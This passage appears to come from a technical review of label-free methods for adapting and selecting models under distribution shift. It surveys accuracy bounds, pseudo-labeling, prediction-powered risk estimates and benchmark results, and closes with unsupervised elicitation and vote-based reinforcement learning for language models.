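Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks. Where target accuracy was linearly related to source accuracy, their estimates of target accuracy were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. The relationship did not hold for tumour slides from different hospitals, where source accuracy explained only 26% of the variation in target accuracy. Source agreement explained only 23% of the variation in target agreement on those slides, so this failure could be detected without labels. The accuracy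 and agreement lines coincided only for neural networks, not for other classifiers such as random forests.

The match between the lines has been observed in networks that were not trained to agree on the target data. If a developer rewarded that agreement, training could increase it by leading the networks to make the same mistakes, and the line would then predict a higher accuracy than any of them has.

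### Searching for a critic that disagrees

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) look for an upper limit on the target error. They keep the classifier $h$ fixed and train a *critic* $h'$ to agree with it on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the disagreement rate on target inputs minus the rate on source inputs, $D_T(h,h') - D_S(h,h')$. Training the critic resembles the search for a worst rival in the alignment bounds, but a different assumption replaces the unknown joint error $\lambda$.

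If the true labels came from a rule $y^*$, the classifier's target error would equal its source error plus its discrepancy with $y^*$. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large. With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples, the following then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_T(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \hat D_T(h,h') - \hat D_S(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}.$$

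Suppose the classifier misclassifies 5% of source scans, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source scans and 20% of target scans. The first three terms give 23%. With 10,000 scans from each distribution and $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling margin adds 3.4 points.

Rosenfeld and Garg keep the limit low enough to be useful by allowing only linear critics, which work from the network's features or its final class scores. They argue that a high target error is unlikely, though not impossible, if no simple rule that fits the source would give the classifier one.

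They tested the bound on 11 image datasets with networks from several training methods. Domain-adversarial networks have separate columns in the table. "Held" is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

| Estimator | Average miss, other networks | Average miss, domain-adversarial | Held, other networks | Held, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 10.8 points | 12% | 2% |
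| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 8.4 points | 30% | 18% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 19.2 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 points | 9.4 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points | 76% | 42% |

An estimator that was too high as often as it was too low would be at or above the true error about half the time. Both confidence methods were less often that high, so they tended to underestimate the error, and this bias grew as the true error rose. The critic's limit was a much more reliable upper bound, but it was often far above the true error.

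The domain-adversarial columns are nearly a direct test of this section's question, because domain-adversarial training indirectly shrinks the discrepancy. One way to tell target inputs from source inputs is to guess "target" whenever the critic and the classifier disagree. In the example above, this guess is right 59% of the time on an equal mix of source and target scans. If training makes source and target features so similar that no such guess is right more than 52% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 4 points, whatever the true target error. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that the bound would be less reliable for these networks. With class scores, it failed in a quarter of cases, where the true error exceeded the bound by 5.3 points on average.

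The comparison is less informative about confidence methods, because some of the other networks were trained with FixMatch, which itself pushes predictions towards high confidence. No network in the study was trained directly against the critic, which would be a harder test of the bound.

A badly trained critic also makes the limit too low. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's score for the classifier's chosen class with the average of its scores for the other classes. Suppose the critic gives the chosen class a score of 2 and the other two classes scores of 5 and −5. The critic disagrees with the classifier, since 5 is the highest score, but the average of the other scores is 0, so the loss is still 2.13. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* replaces this loss with $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the critic's probability for the classifier's class. The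 loss in this example is then 0.05, and training can concentrate on inputs where the critic still agrees with the classifier.

The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. With either loss, the limit still failed more often than its guarantee allowed when $\delta$ was small.

### Labels from a separate model

The scores above depend on a candidate's own confidence or features, or on its agreement with related networks, so training can change the evidence along with the classifier. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, which the *Annals of Statistics* published in 2026, prevents this by giving the job of labelling to a separate model. The original method predicts numbers. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, extended it to classification. With two labels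 it works as follows:

1. Split the labelled source data at random into two halves.
2. Train the candidates on one half, each with a different penalty on complexity.
3. Train a labelling model on the other half, with a very small penalty.
4. Use the labelling model to give each target input a probability $q$ of having label 1.
5. Choose the candidate whose probabilities $p$ have the lowest average of $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$ over the target inputs.

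A candidate cannot lower its score by changing $q$, and the random errors of the labelling model are independent of the candidates' errors. The small penalty in step 3 makes individual labels noisier but reduces their systematic error. This trade-off helps because noise partly cancels over many target inputs, while systematic error can consistently favour the wrong candidate. In a simulation, the chosen model's excess risk (its risk above that of the true rule) was 0.011 with a suitably small penalty and 0.114 with a penalty 100 times larger.

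Step 5 uses the labelling model's probabilities as labels because rounding them would reward overconfidence. Suppose the labelling model gives a scan a 70% chance of tumour. A candidate that also gives 70% has a loss of 0.61, and one that gives 99% has a loss of 1.39. If the label were rounded to "tumour", the losses would be 0.36 and 0.01, so the overconfident candidate would have the lower loss.

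Weill and Wang prove that the chosen model $\hat f$ has a target risk close to that of the true rule $f^*$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

$$R_T(\hat f) - R_T(f^*) \lesssim n_{\text{eff}}^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)} + \frac{1}{n_0},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of unlabelled target inputs and $\alpha\ge1$ describes how smooth the allowed rules are. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of labelled target examples that the source data are worth. If no kind of input is more than 10 times as common in the target as in the source, 10,000 source examples are worth at least 1,000. The method doesn't need to know how large the shift is.

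The guarantee holds only under covariate shift, and only if every kind of target input also occurs in the source. It also covers only kernel methods, which fit smooth functions, and assumes the true rule belongs to the class being fitted. The labelling model and the candidates learn from the same source distribution, so if a label's meaning has changed at the new hospital, they can all be wrong in the same way.

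In a test that met the covariate-shift condition, Weill and Wang classified two varieties of raisin after splitting the data to create a shift. Over 100 runs, the average target log loss was 0.502 when they chose the model using source data, 0.469 using the better of two importance-weighting methods, 0.428 using the separate labelling model, and 0.373 using target labels.

They also used the method to decide when to stop training a large image network on tumour slides, a use the theory does not cover. Stopping points chosen by source validation were late and gave an average target log loss of 2.09 over three runs. Using the labelling model to choose them reduced this to 0.82, compared with 0.43 for the best stopping points.

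These results concern choosing from a short list. A network trained freely to minimise the score in step 5 would learn to reproduce $q$, including all the labelling model's mistakes, because the loss is lowest when $p = q$. Weill and Wang leave repeated rounds of labelling and retraining for future work.

### What a few target labels buy

A small random sample of labelled target examples can measure the bias that unlabelled data do not remove. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines such a sample with a model's predictions on a larger unlabelled set to give confidence intervals that are valid without any assumption about the model.

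Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply this to a classifier's risk. With $N$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_j$, $n$ labelled examples and predicted labels $\tilde y$, the estimate is

$$\hat R_T = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\eta\,\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)\big].$$

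The original method sets $\eta = 1$. The first term is then the risk computed from the predicted labels, and the second corrects it by the average difference between the real and predicted losses on the labelled sample.

Suppose a labelling model predicts labels for 10,000 unlabelled scans, and the classifier's predictions differ from those labels on 12% of the scans. A pathologist labels another 200 scans. The classifier is wrong on 36 of these (18%) according to the pathologist's labels, but on only 22 (11%) according to the labelling model's. Adding the 7-point difference to the original 12% gives an estimated risk of 19%.

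If the predicted labels missed 16 of the 36 real errors and added 2 false ones, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.1 points. Using the 200 real labels alone would give 2.7 points, and reaching 2.1 points without the predictions would take about 340 real labels.

Poor predictions can make the corrected estimate noisier than the labelled sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore uses the data to set $\eta$, the weight on the predictions, and moves it towards zero when they are unhelpful. Using the classifier to label its own inputs adds nothing to an estimate of its error rate, because those labels always match its predictions.

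The correction is unbiased for a classifier that the developer fixed before looking at the labelled sample. If the developer uses the same 200 labels to choose among many classifiers, selection error returns. For example, if 100 candidates each had a true error of 20% and the noise in their estimates were independent, the lowest estimate would be about 13%. Measuring the chosen classifier's error on a separate labelled sample avoids this.

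Choosing between only two candidates causes much less underestimation, since the lower of two equally noisy estimates is on average about 0.6 standard deviations too low, compared with 2.5 for the lowest of 100. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (Zhou, 2026) limits its use of labelled target data to such a choice, using some of the data to train a correction to an existing predictor and the rest to decide whether to keep the correction. In a simulation with 20 labelled points and a predictor that was already perfect, always applying the correction gave an average squared error of 0.034. The held-out check rejected the correction in 65% of runs and reduced the error to 0.003.

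## How much do these methods improve accuracy on real shifts?

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that introduced a method, and the method's developers chose the tests. Gains are usually smaller in larger comparisons that test many methods on the same data with the same networks.

### Eight real-world datasets

The tumour slides from different hospitals belong to WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts occur in real use. In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS 2.0, which added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of these datasets. They compared source-only training with methods that align features, self-train, or pretrain on the unlabelled data. They tuned each method by random search on labelled data from domains other than the target.

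The table gives the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs on the target. Higher is better on every measure.

| Task | Measure | Source-only | Best method with unlabelled data | Worst method with unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides | Accuracy | 82.0 ± 7.4% | 91.4 ± 2.0% | 67.7 ± 8.2% |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 ± 1.5% | 37.8 ± 0.6% | 32.1 ± 2.0% |
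| Animals in camera-trap photos | F1 score, averaged over species | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 32.1 ± 0.7 | 27.9 ± 0.4 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Correlation | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.30 ± 0.11 |
| Wheat heads in field photos | Accuracy | 50.5 ± 1.7% | 49.3 ± 3.7% | 42.7 ± 4.8% |
| Activity of molecules | Average precision | 28.3 ± 0.1 | 27.5 ± 0.1 | 19.7 ± 0.1 |
| Toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy | 66.6 ± 1.6% | 66.9 ± 2.6% | 65.7 ± 2.3% |
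| Product reviews | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2 ± 0.8% | 53.9 ± 0.7% | 52.3 ± 1.1% |

Only the first two rows show a clear gain. On the tumour slides, the best method was SwAV, a form of contrastive pretraining. On land use, it was Noisy Student, which finishes training one network on the labelled data, uses it to label the target images, and then trains a new network on altered versions of those images. FixMatch relabels every batch from the start of training, and reached only 71.0% on the tumour slides, compared with 86.7% for Noisy Student. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that changing the pseudo-labels so often may reduce accuracy.

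Data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image, accounts for much of the improvement on the tumour slides. It raised source-only accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without any unlabelled data. The alterations included random colour changes, which imitate the differences between hospitals' stains. SwAV, which also used unlabelled slides, reached 91.4%, but augmentation alone had supplied 11.2 of the 20.6 points it gained over the original 70.8%.

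SwAV, Noisy Student and FixMatch all rely on augmentation, which limits where they can be used. Cropping a photo of a wheat field can remove some of the wheat heads that the model has to find, and augmentations for molecules and text are less developed. A separate problem with the camera-trap data was that the unlabelled photos came from cameras other than the target ones.

### Smaller gains under equal tuning

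In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) re-ran methods from 20 papers on standard image benchmarks. For Office-31 and Office-Home, every method started from the same network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. For each method and transfer, they tried 100 random settings, chose the best using target labels, and averaged five runs.

Papers from 2021 reported that the best method beat source-only training by an average of 26.5 points on Office-31 and 32.5 points on Office-Home, on the transfer with the largest gain. Musgrave and colleagues found largest gains of 16.4 points on Office-31 and 12.7 points on Office-Home. The gains were even smaller when averaged over all transfers.

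| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| Entropy minimisation | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| Best method | 88.7% | 69.8% |
| Worst method | 76.2% | 56.2% |

The best method on Office-Home was minimum class confusion, which penalises predictions that divide their probability between classes. But it reached only 63.1% when the source was plain handwritten digits and the target was digits on coloured backgrounds, compared with 57.7% for source-only training and 93.8% for domain-adversarial training. A developer therefore can't assume that the best method on one benchmark will be the best on another shift.

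Musgrave and colleagues also checked how earlier researchers had tuned their methods. Of 49 papers, 35 came with official code, and the code for 30 of those used all the target labels for tuning. Six papers reported using a score that needs no target labels, but the code for five of them used target labels.

### Tuning without target labels

Musgrave and colleagues found that choosing models by label-free scores often reduced accuracy by more than the differences between methods. In one Office-31 transfer, from Amazon product pictures to camera photographs, the best model they had trained was 95.6% accurate. Deep embedded validation chose a model that was 3.2% accurate, which is chance level for 31 classes. Discarding models with poor source accuracy raised this to 73.3%, still below the 78.3% that source-only training reached on a held-out part of the same target data.

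Kaichao You and colleagues had found that deep embedded validation worked almost as well as target labels, but they used it to tune a single method. Musgrave and colleagues also got better results when the method was fixed in advance, though these varied widely. Domain-adversarial training scored 5.5 ± 6.5 points lower when tuned with deep embedded validation than when tuned on target labels, a loss about as large as the method's earlier gain on Office-31.

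*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 simpler methods on 51 real shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals. Most reweight or transform fixed features before training an ordinary classifier. The researchers tuned each method with a label-free score, but chose that score by the average target accuracy it produced, so the results are slightly optimistic.

Linear optimal transport, which stretches, rotates and shifts the source features to match the target, had the best average rank. Its accuracy was within a point of source-only training on four of the eight datasets and 4 to 10 points higher on three. On the eighth, newsgroup posts, accuracy rose from 59% to 82%. More flexible transformations sometimes did better but were riskier. One raised accuracy on newsgroup posts to 83% but lowered it on product reviews from 70% to 62%. Some flexible methods were up to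 10 points less accurate when tuned without target labels than when tuned with them.

Reweighting rarely changed the result much, and tuning often selected nearly equal weights. Lalou and colleagues suggest that some kinds of target input were missing from the source, which would break the assumption that reweighting relies on.

Circular validation was the most informative score. It adapts a model from source to target and back, then checks how many of the source labels the model recovers. Its correlation with target accuracy was 0.71, compared with almost zero for deep embedded validation and prediction entropy. Even so, models with a nearly perfect circular validation score had target accuracies from 50% to 100%.

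### When label frequencies change too

Most adaptation benchmarks keep each class about as common in the target as in the source, which makes adaptation easier. For *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) took 56 source–target pairs from 14 datasets and resampled the target classes to create 560 pairs, with label shifts ranging from none to severe. If two classes started out equally common, the share of one would typically move by about 15 percentage points at the mildest simulated setting and 41 at the most severe. The researchers chose learning rates and stopping points using held-out source data.

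With little or no label shift, the adaptation methods often beat source-only training. On images, all of them except Noisy Student tended to do worse than source-only training under the most severe label shift. The alignment bounds predict this for domain-adversarial training, but self-training and test-time adaptation showed the same weakness in the experiments.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections to each method:

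1. Before each pass through the data, sample the classes equally often, using true labels for the source and predicted labels for the target.
2. After training, estimate how common each class is in the target and adjust the classifier's probabilities to match.

The corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large label shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when class frequencies had not changed. The second correction uses estimators that assume only the class frequencies shift. It still helped on these datasets, which violate that assumption. With both corrections, FixMatch did best on images and a domain-adversarial method did best on tabular data. On text, source-only training with just the second correction did best.

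The lack of target labels still reduced accuracy substantially in some cases. Using those labels only to decide when to stop training would have raised accuracy by about 2 points on image data and 8 points on tabular data.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Adaptation may have little to add if a large pretrained model has already learned features that work on the target, but the evidence for this is mixed. Lalou and colleagues represented text with features from pretrained language models. On product reviews, a classifier trained on source labels reached 70% accuracy, and one trained on target labels reached only 73%. On newsgroup posts, the figures were 59% and 100%, so a large gap remained despite pretraining.

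Minimum class confusion also raised the accuracy of image networks pretrained on ImageNet, from 77% to 83% on Office-31 and from 58% to 66% on Office-Home, again without target labels for tuning. In Kang and Guo's experiments with CLIP, a much larger pretrained model, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 18 points.

More pretraining on target text doesn't necessarily help. In WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues continued training BERT to fill in missing words in unlabelled comments and reviews, but classification did not improve. They suggest that BERT's original training text already resembled this text.

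### From simulated to real gamma-ray spectra

In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) reported some of the largest recent gains. A gamma-ray spectrum records how many photons a detector receives at each energy, and its peaks identify the radioactive isotope that emitted the photons. Labelled measurements are expensive, so the researchers trained classifiers on 1.4 million simulated spectra and adapted them to unlabelled spectra from handheld detectors. They tested seven methods on five network designs, with ten runs of each.

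For one type of detector, matching features by maximum mean discrepancy raised a transformer's accuracy from 75.4 ± 1.4% to 90.4 ± 2.2%. Across both detectors and all five designs, the best method for each, chosen by test accuracy, gained an average of 14.9 percentage points. The researchers kept target labels in the validation set, and if those labels guided the search for settings, a developer without them should expect smaller gains.

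The adapted classifier made better use of the peaks. For potassium-40, the original classifier relied on a peak that the detector itself produces, while the adapted one used the isotope's characteristic peak at a much higher energy. Accuracy on potassium-40 rose from 17% to 83%. Calibration also improved, with the average difference between confidence and accuracy falling from 21.8 to 4.4 percentage points.

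Gains were much smaller when both source and target data came from simulators. In that task, the network estimated the proportions of up to 14 isotopes in a mixture. Domain-adversarial training raised a transformer's score from 65.3 ± 0.4% to 69.1 ± 0.6%, and no method improved the convolutional network. Feature plots were a poor guide to the improvement, since source and target looked much better aligned after adaptation in this task, but the plots changed little in the successful move to real spectra.

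### Hate speech with a different definition

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) tested BERT classifiers on six transfers between three collections of social media posts. They measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random non-hateful one, which is 50% for guessing, and averaged each result over three runs. They also used LLaMA-3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to classify the target posts, and trained BERT on its confident answers.

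| Method, without human target labels | Mean score | Range across transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only BERT | 67.2% | 61.2–70.4% |
| BERT trained on its own confident labels | 64.7% | 57.3–71.5% |
| BERT trained on LLaMA-3's confident labels | 86.1% | 76.7–96.7% |
| LLaMA-3 used directly | 87.4% | 79.9–94.5% |

Self-training lowered the score on three of the six transfers and raised it on one. It had no effect on the other two because BERT was never at least 85% confident about a target post. LLaMA-3 added information that was in neither the source labels nor BERT's own predictions. The quality of the labelling model mattered, since labels from a 1-billion-parameter model brought BERT to only 76.6%.

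The collections also define hate differently, so part of the shift is a concept shift. One covers hate against women and immigrants, while another counts as hateful many posts that most annotators had called only offensive. LLaMA-3's confident labels differed from the human labels on 7% of posts in one collection, 24% in another and 35% in the third. In the third, nearly all the differences were on posts labelled hateful by LLaMA-3 but not in the dataset. More unlabelled posts would not show how its annotators defined hate.

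### How much of the gap adaptation closes

Gains are easier to compare as a share of the accuracy gap between source-only training and training with target labels. For the transfer to real spectra, adaptation closed 61% of this gap (15.0 of 24.6 points). The studies used different tuning rules, so small differences in the last column mean little.

| Shift and method | Source-only | Adapted | Trained with target labels | Share of gap closed |
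|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated to real spectra, maximum mean discrepancy | 75.4% | 90.4% | 100% | 61% |
| Newsgroup posts, linear optimal transport | 59% | 82% | 100% | 56% |
| Office-Home, minimum class confusion | 58% | 66% | 83% | 32% |
| Between simulators, domain-adversarial training | 65.3% | 69.1% | 89.5% | 16% |
| Land use in later years, Noisy Student | 34.8% | 37.8% | 58.7% | 13% |
| Product reviews, linear optimal transport | 70% | 70% | 73% | 0% |

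A large gap leaves room for improvement but doesn't guarantee it. The clearest successes involved new stains, detectors or backgrounds, which change how inputs look without changing what the labels mean. Augmentation can imitate some of these changes, and alignment can remove others if the classes stay distinct. Lalou and colleagues found that flexible feature transformations worked well with 2 or 10 classes and poorly with 31 or 65, perhaps because there are more ways to match the wrong classes when there are more of them.

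A better starting model gives self-training more accurate pseudo-labels, but it can also leave fewer errors to correct. Adaptation is most promising when the starting model makes many mistakes on the target data but still separates the classes well enough for training on unlabelled data to correct those mistakes.

### What a few human labels add

In the hate-speech study, training on 200 randomly chosen target posts with human labels raised BERT's mean score to 76.5%. Self-training, with access to thousands of unlabelled posts, reached 64.7%. Labels from LLaMA-3 raised the score more than the 200 human labels did, and combining LLaMA-3's labels with human labels gave the highest score at every budget in the table.

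| Human labels | Human labels alone | Human and LLaMA-3 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| 1,000 | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| 2,000 | 89.1% | 89.9% |

When Shubeli and colleagues got human labels for posts on which BERT and LLaMA-3 disagreed, 27% of those labels corrected a LLaMA-3 mistake in the training set, compared with 19% for randomly chosen posts. The best combination needed 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the transfer, to beat every method that used none. The researchers identified that combination from test results, so a developer without those results might need more labels.

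Target labels are also useful for choosing a model. Deep embedded validation selected a model with 73.3% accuracy when one with 95.6% was available. Testing both on 100 labelled images would easily tell them apart, with standard errors of about 4 and 2 points. Musgrave and colleagues argue that any available target labels should be used for training instead, and that money spent on unreliable adaptation might be better spent on labelling.

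A classifier trained on labels from one part of the target distribution may not work well on another part. One hate-speech collection has an official test set that differs from its training posts. After training on LLaMA-3's labels and 2,000 human labels, BERT scored 65.7% and 68.3% on that test set in the two transfers. LLaMA-3 scored 76.3% when used directly.

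## Do such objectives work for language models on tasks people cannot label?

Developers usually train a language model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on answers that people have written or rated. This works for questions people can judge, but less well for those they can't, such as whether a long program hides a security flaw. Here the source distribution is easy questions with trustworthy labels, and the target distribution is hard questions without them.

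One option is to fine-tune on the easy questions and hope that accuracy also rises on hard ones, an effect called *easy-to-hard generalisation*. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, using the outputs of thousands of language models. Training on either easy or hard questions did not consistently improve results across the full range of difficulty. We also can't tell from easy labels whether a model has learned to give true answers or the answers people would give.

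*Unsupervised elicitation* uses no labels. It assumes that a model has already learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, and relies on an objective meant to make the model produce the right ones.

### Contrast-consistent search

A statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built an objective on this fact, called *contrast-consistent search*:

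1. Turn each yes–no question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no".
2. Run the language model on both and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activations from each "yes" statement's activations, and do the same for "no". This removes differences that come from the word itself.
4. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that converts activations into a probability that the statement is true. The language model itself doesn't change.

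If the probe gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss is

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is low when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is low when at least one of them is near zero. Probabilities of 50% and 50% give a loss of 0.25, 0% and 0% give 1, and 90% and 10% give 0.01.

When the two probabilities add up to 1, only the second term remains, and like entropy, it falls as the predictions move away from 50%. Unlike entropy minimisation, the method requires opposite answers to opposite statements. The loss is the same if every answer is reversed, since 10% and 90% also give 0.01. Burns and colleagues therefore reported the accuracy of whichever direction was better, and described how one could, in principle, choose between the two without labels.

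The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets with balanced labels. The models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one of the models, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

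Any feature that takes opposite values on the two statements can give a low loss. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method implicitly assumes that truth is the most prominent feature left after step 3 removes the difference between "yes" and "no".

### Letting a strong model overrule its teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses a small model in place of fallible human labellers. Researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels, use it to label more questions, and fine-tune a large model on those imperfect labels. They then measure the *performance gap recovered*, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives as

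$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the large model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a student at 75% has recovered half the gap.

A student trained only on the teacher's labels also learns the teacher's mistakes. An extra confidence term counteracts this. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the loss as

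$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,y_{\text{teacher}})+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f),$$

where CE is the log loss, $f$ the student's prediction and $\hat f$ the student's own most likely answer. The weight $\gamma$ starts at zero and grows during training. The second term is self-training with hard pseudo-labels, so it pushes predictions in the same direction as entropy minimisation, while the first still draws on an outside source of labels.

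Suppose the student gives "true" an 80% probability, so its pseudo-label is "true", and the teacher's label is "false". Together, the two labels act like a single label that is "true" with probability $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.75, training on this question moves the student towards 75%, so it keeps its answer. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, training pulls the student below 50%, and its pseudo-label then becomes "false" too. On a single question, the student can keep an answer that contradicts a firm label only if $\gamma$ is above one half.

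With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In some other settings it helped little or made results worse. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement with GPT-2 models on a harmlessness task. It used a weight of 0.2, which by the calculation above is too small for the student's own prediction to outweigh a firm label.

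### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximisation* looks for a whole set of labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labelled examples $D$ by

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

The first part measures how well a pretrained model predicts each label given all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking as correct two different answers to the same maths problem.

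In one example, the model labels four claims about which of two actions is more harmless. Two compare lying with honesty, in opposite orders, and two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The labels "honesty is more harmless" and "correct code is more harmless" help predict each other because both fit the model's concept of harmlessness.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it correct poor early choices. The chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 falls from 61% at the start to about 2% after 1,000 steps.

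Entropy minimisation rewards confidence in each answer separately, whereas this score rewards labels that express a single concept. Both can collapse into giving every example the same label. This score allows that because identical labels are easy to predict from one another. Without the penalty for contradictions, the algorithm nearly always ended up with identical labels when comparing chatbot responses.

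The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3 models on each kind of label. The model for the maths task had 8 billion parameters, and the model for the next two tasks had 70 billion.

| Task | Model's own labels | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
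| Choosing the better chatbot response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The last task comes closest to one that people can't label, because human annotators were only about 60% accurate on it. Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, also trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with human preference labels and one with labels from this method. Another Anthropic model rated them about equal on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

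Wen and colleagues showed where the method fails by pretending to like only poems that mention the sun. When they asked the model which of two poems was better, it did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the unlabelled poems indicated this preference.

### Rewards from a model's own votes

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning by rewarding correct answers. *Test-time reinforcement learning*, introduced in 2025, does not require the correct answers to be known. The model answers each question many times, and every response that matches the most common answer is rewarded. Other methods from the same year apply entropy minimisation by rewarding low entropy in the model's word-by-word predictions. Voting depends only on the final answers, so different lines of reasoning can receive the same reward.

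*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites the best-known result. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4% of the time before training on votes and 85.2% afterwards.

The reward favours whichever answer is already most common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if the majority answer has probability $p$, a fully completed round of training raises it to

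$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds, whether or not it is correct. Real training completes only part of each round. He and colleagues prove that the model still ends up always giving its initial majority answer, provided the majority never changes and every update makes it more probable.

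### Do the gains last?

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewards based on votes worked at least as well as rewards for correct answers. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the training settings altered when this happened but almost never prevented it, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy to repetitive text.

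The starting model also mattered. Vote rewards for one Llama base model had almost stopped matching correctness by step 40, while those for a small Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples were still accurate more than 80% of the time.

Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems avoided the collapse, whereas training on 512 or more did not. He et al. suggest that with so few problems the model memorises particular answers and changes little elsewhere. They also trained the model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all its initial majority answers were wrong. It settled on wrong answers to those problems, but its accuracy on other maths tests improved.

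Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the way each training step combines updates from hundreds of questions. A question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A few wrong votes therefore have little effect if their updates point in unrelated directions, much as similar scans outweighed a misclassified one in the earlier example. On five models, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error.

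Reward errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out as random ones do. Wilson and colleagues compared the update from altered rewards with the update from correct rewards, using a cosine that is 1 when both point the same way. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule that penalised long correct responses and rewarded short wrong ones lowered it to 0.29. Reversing about 30% by this rule lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

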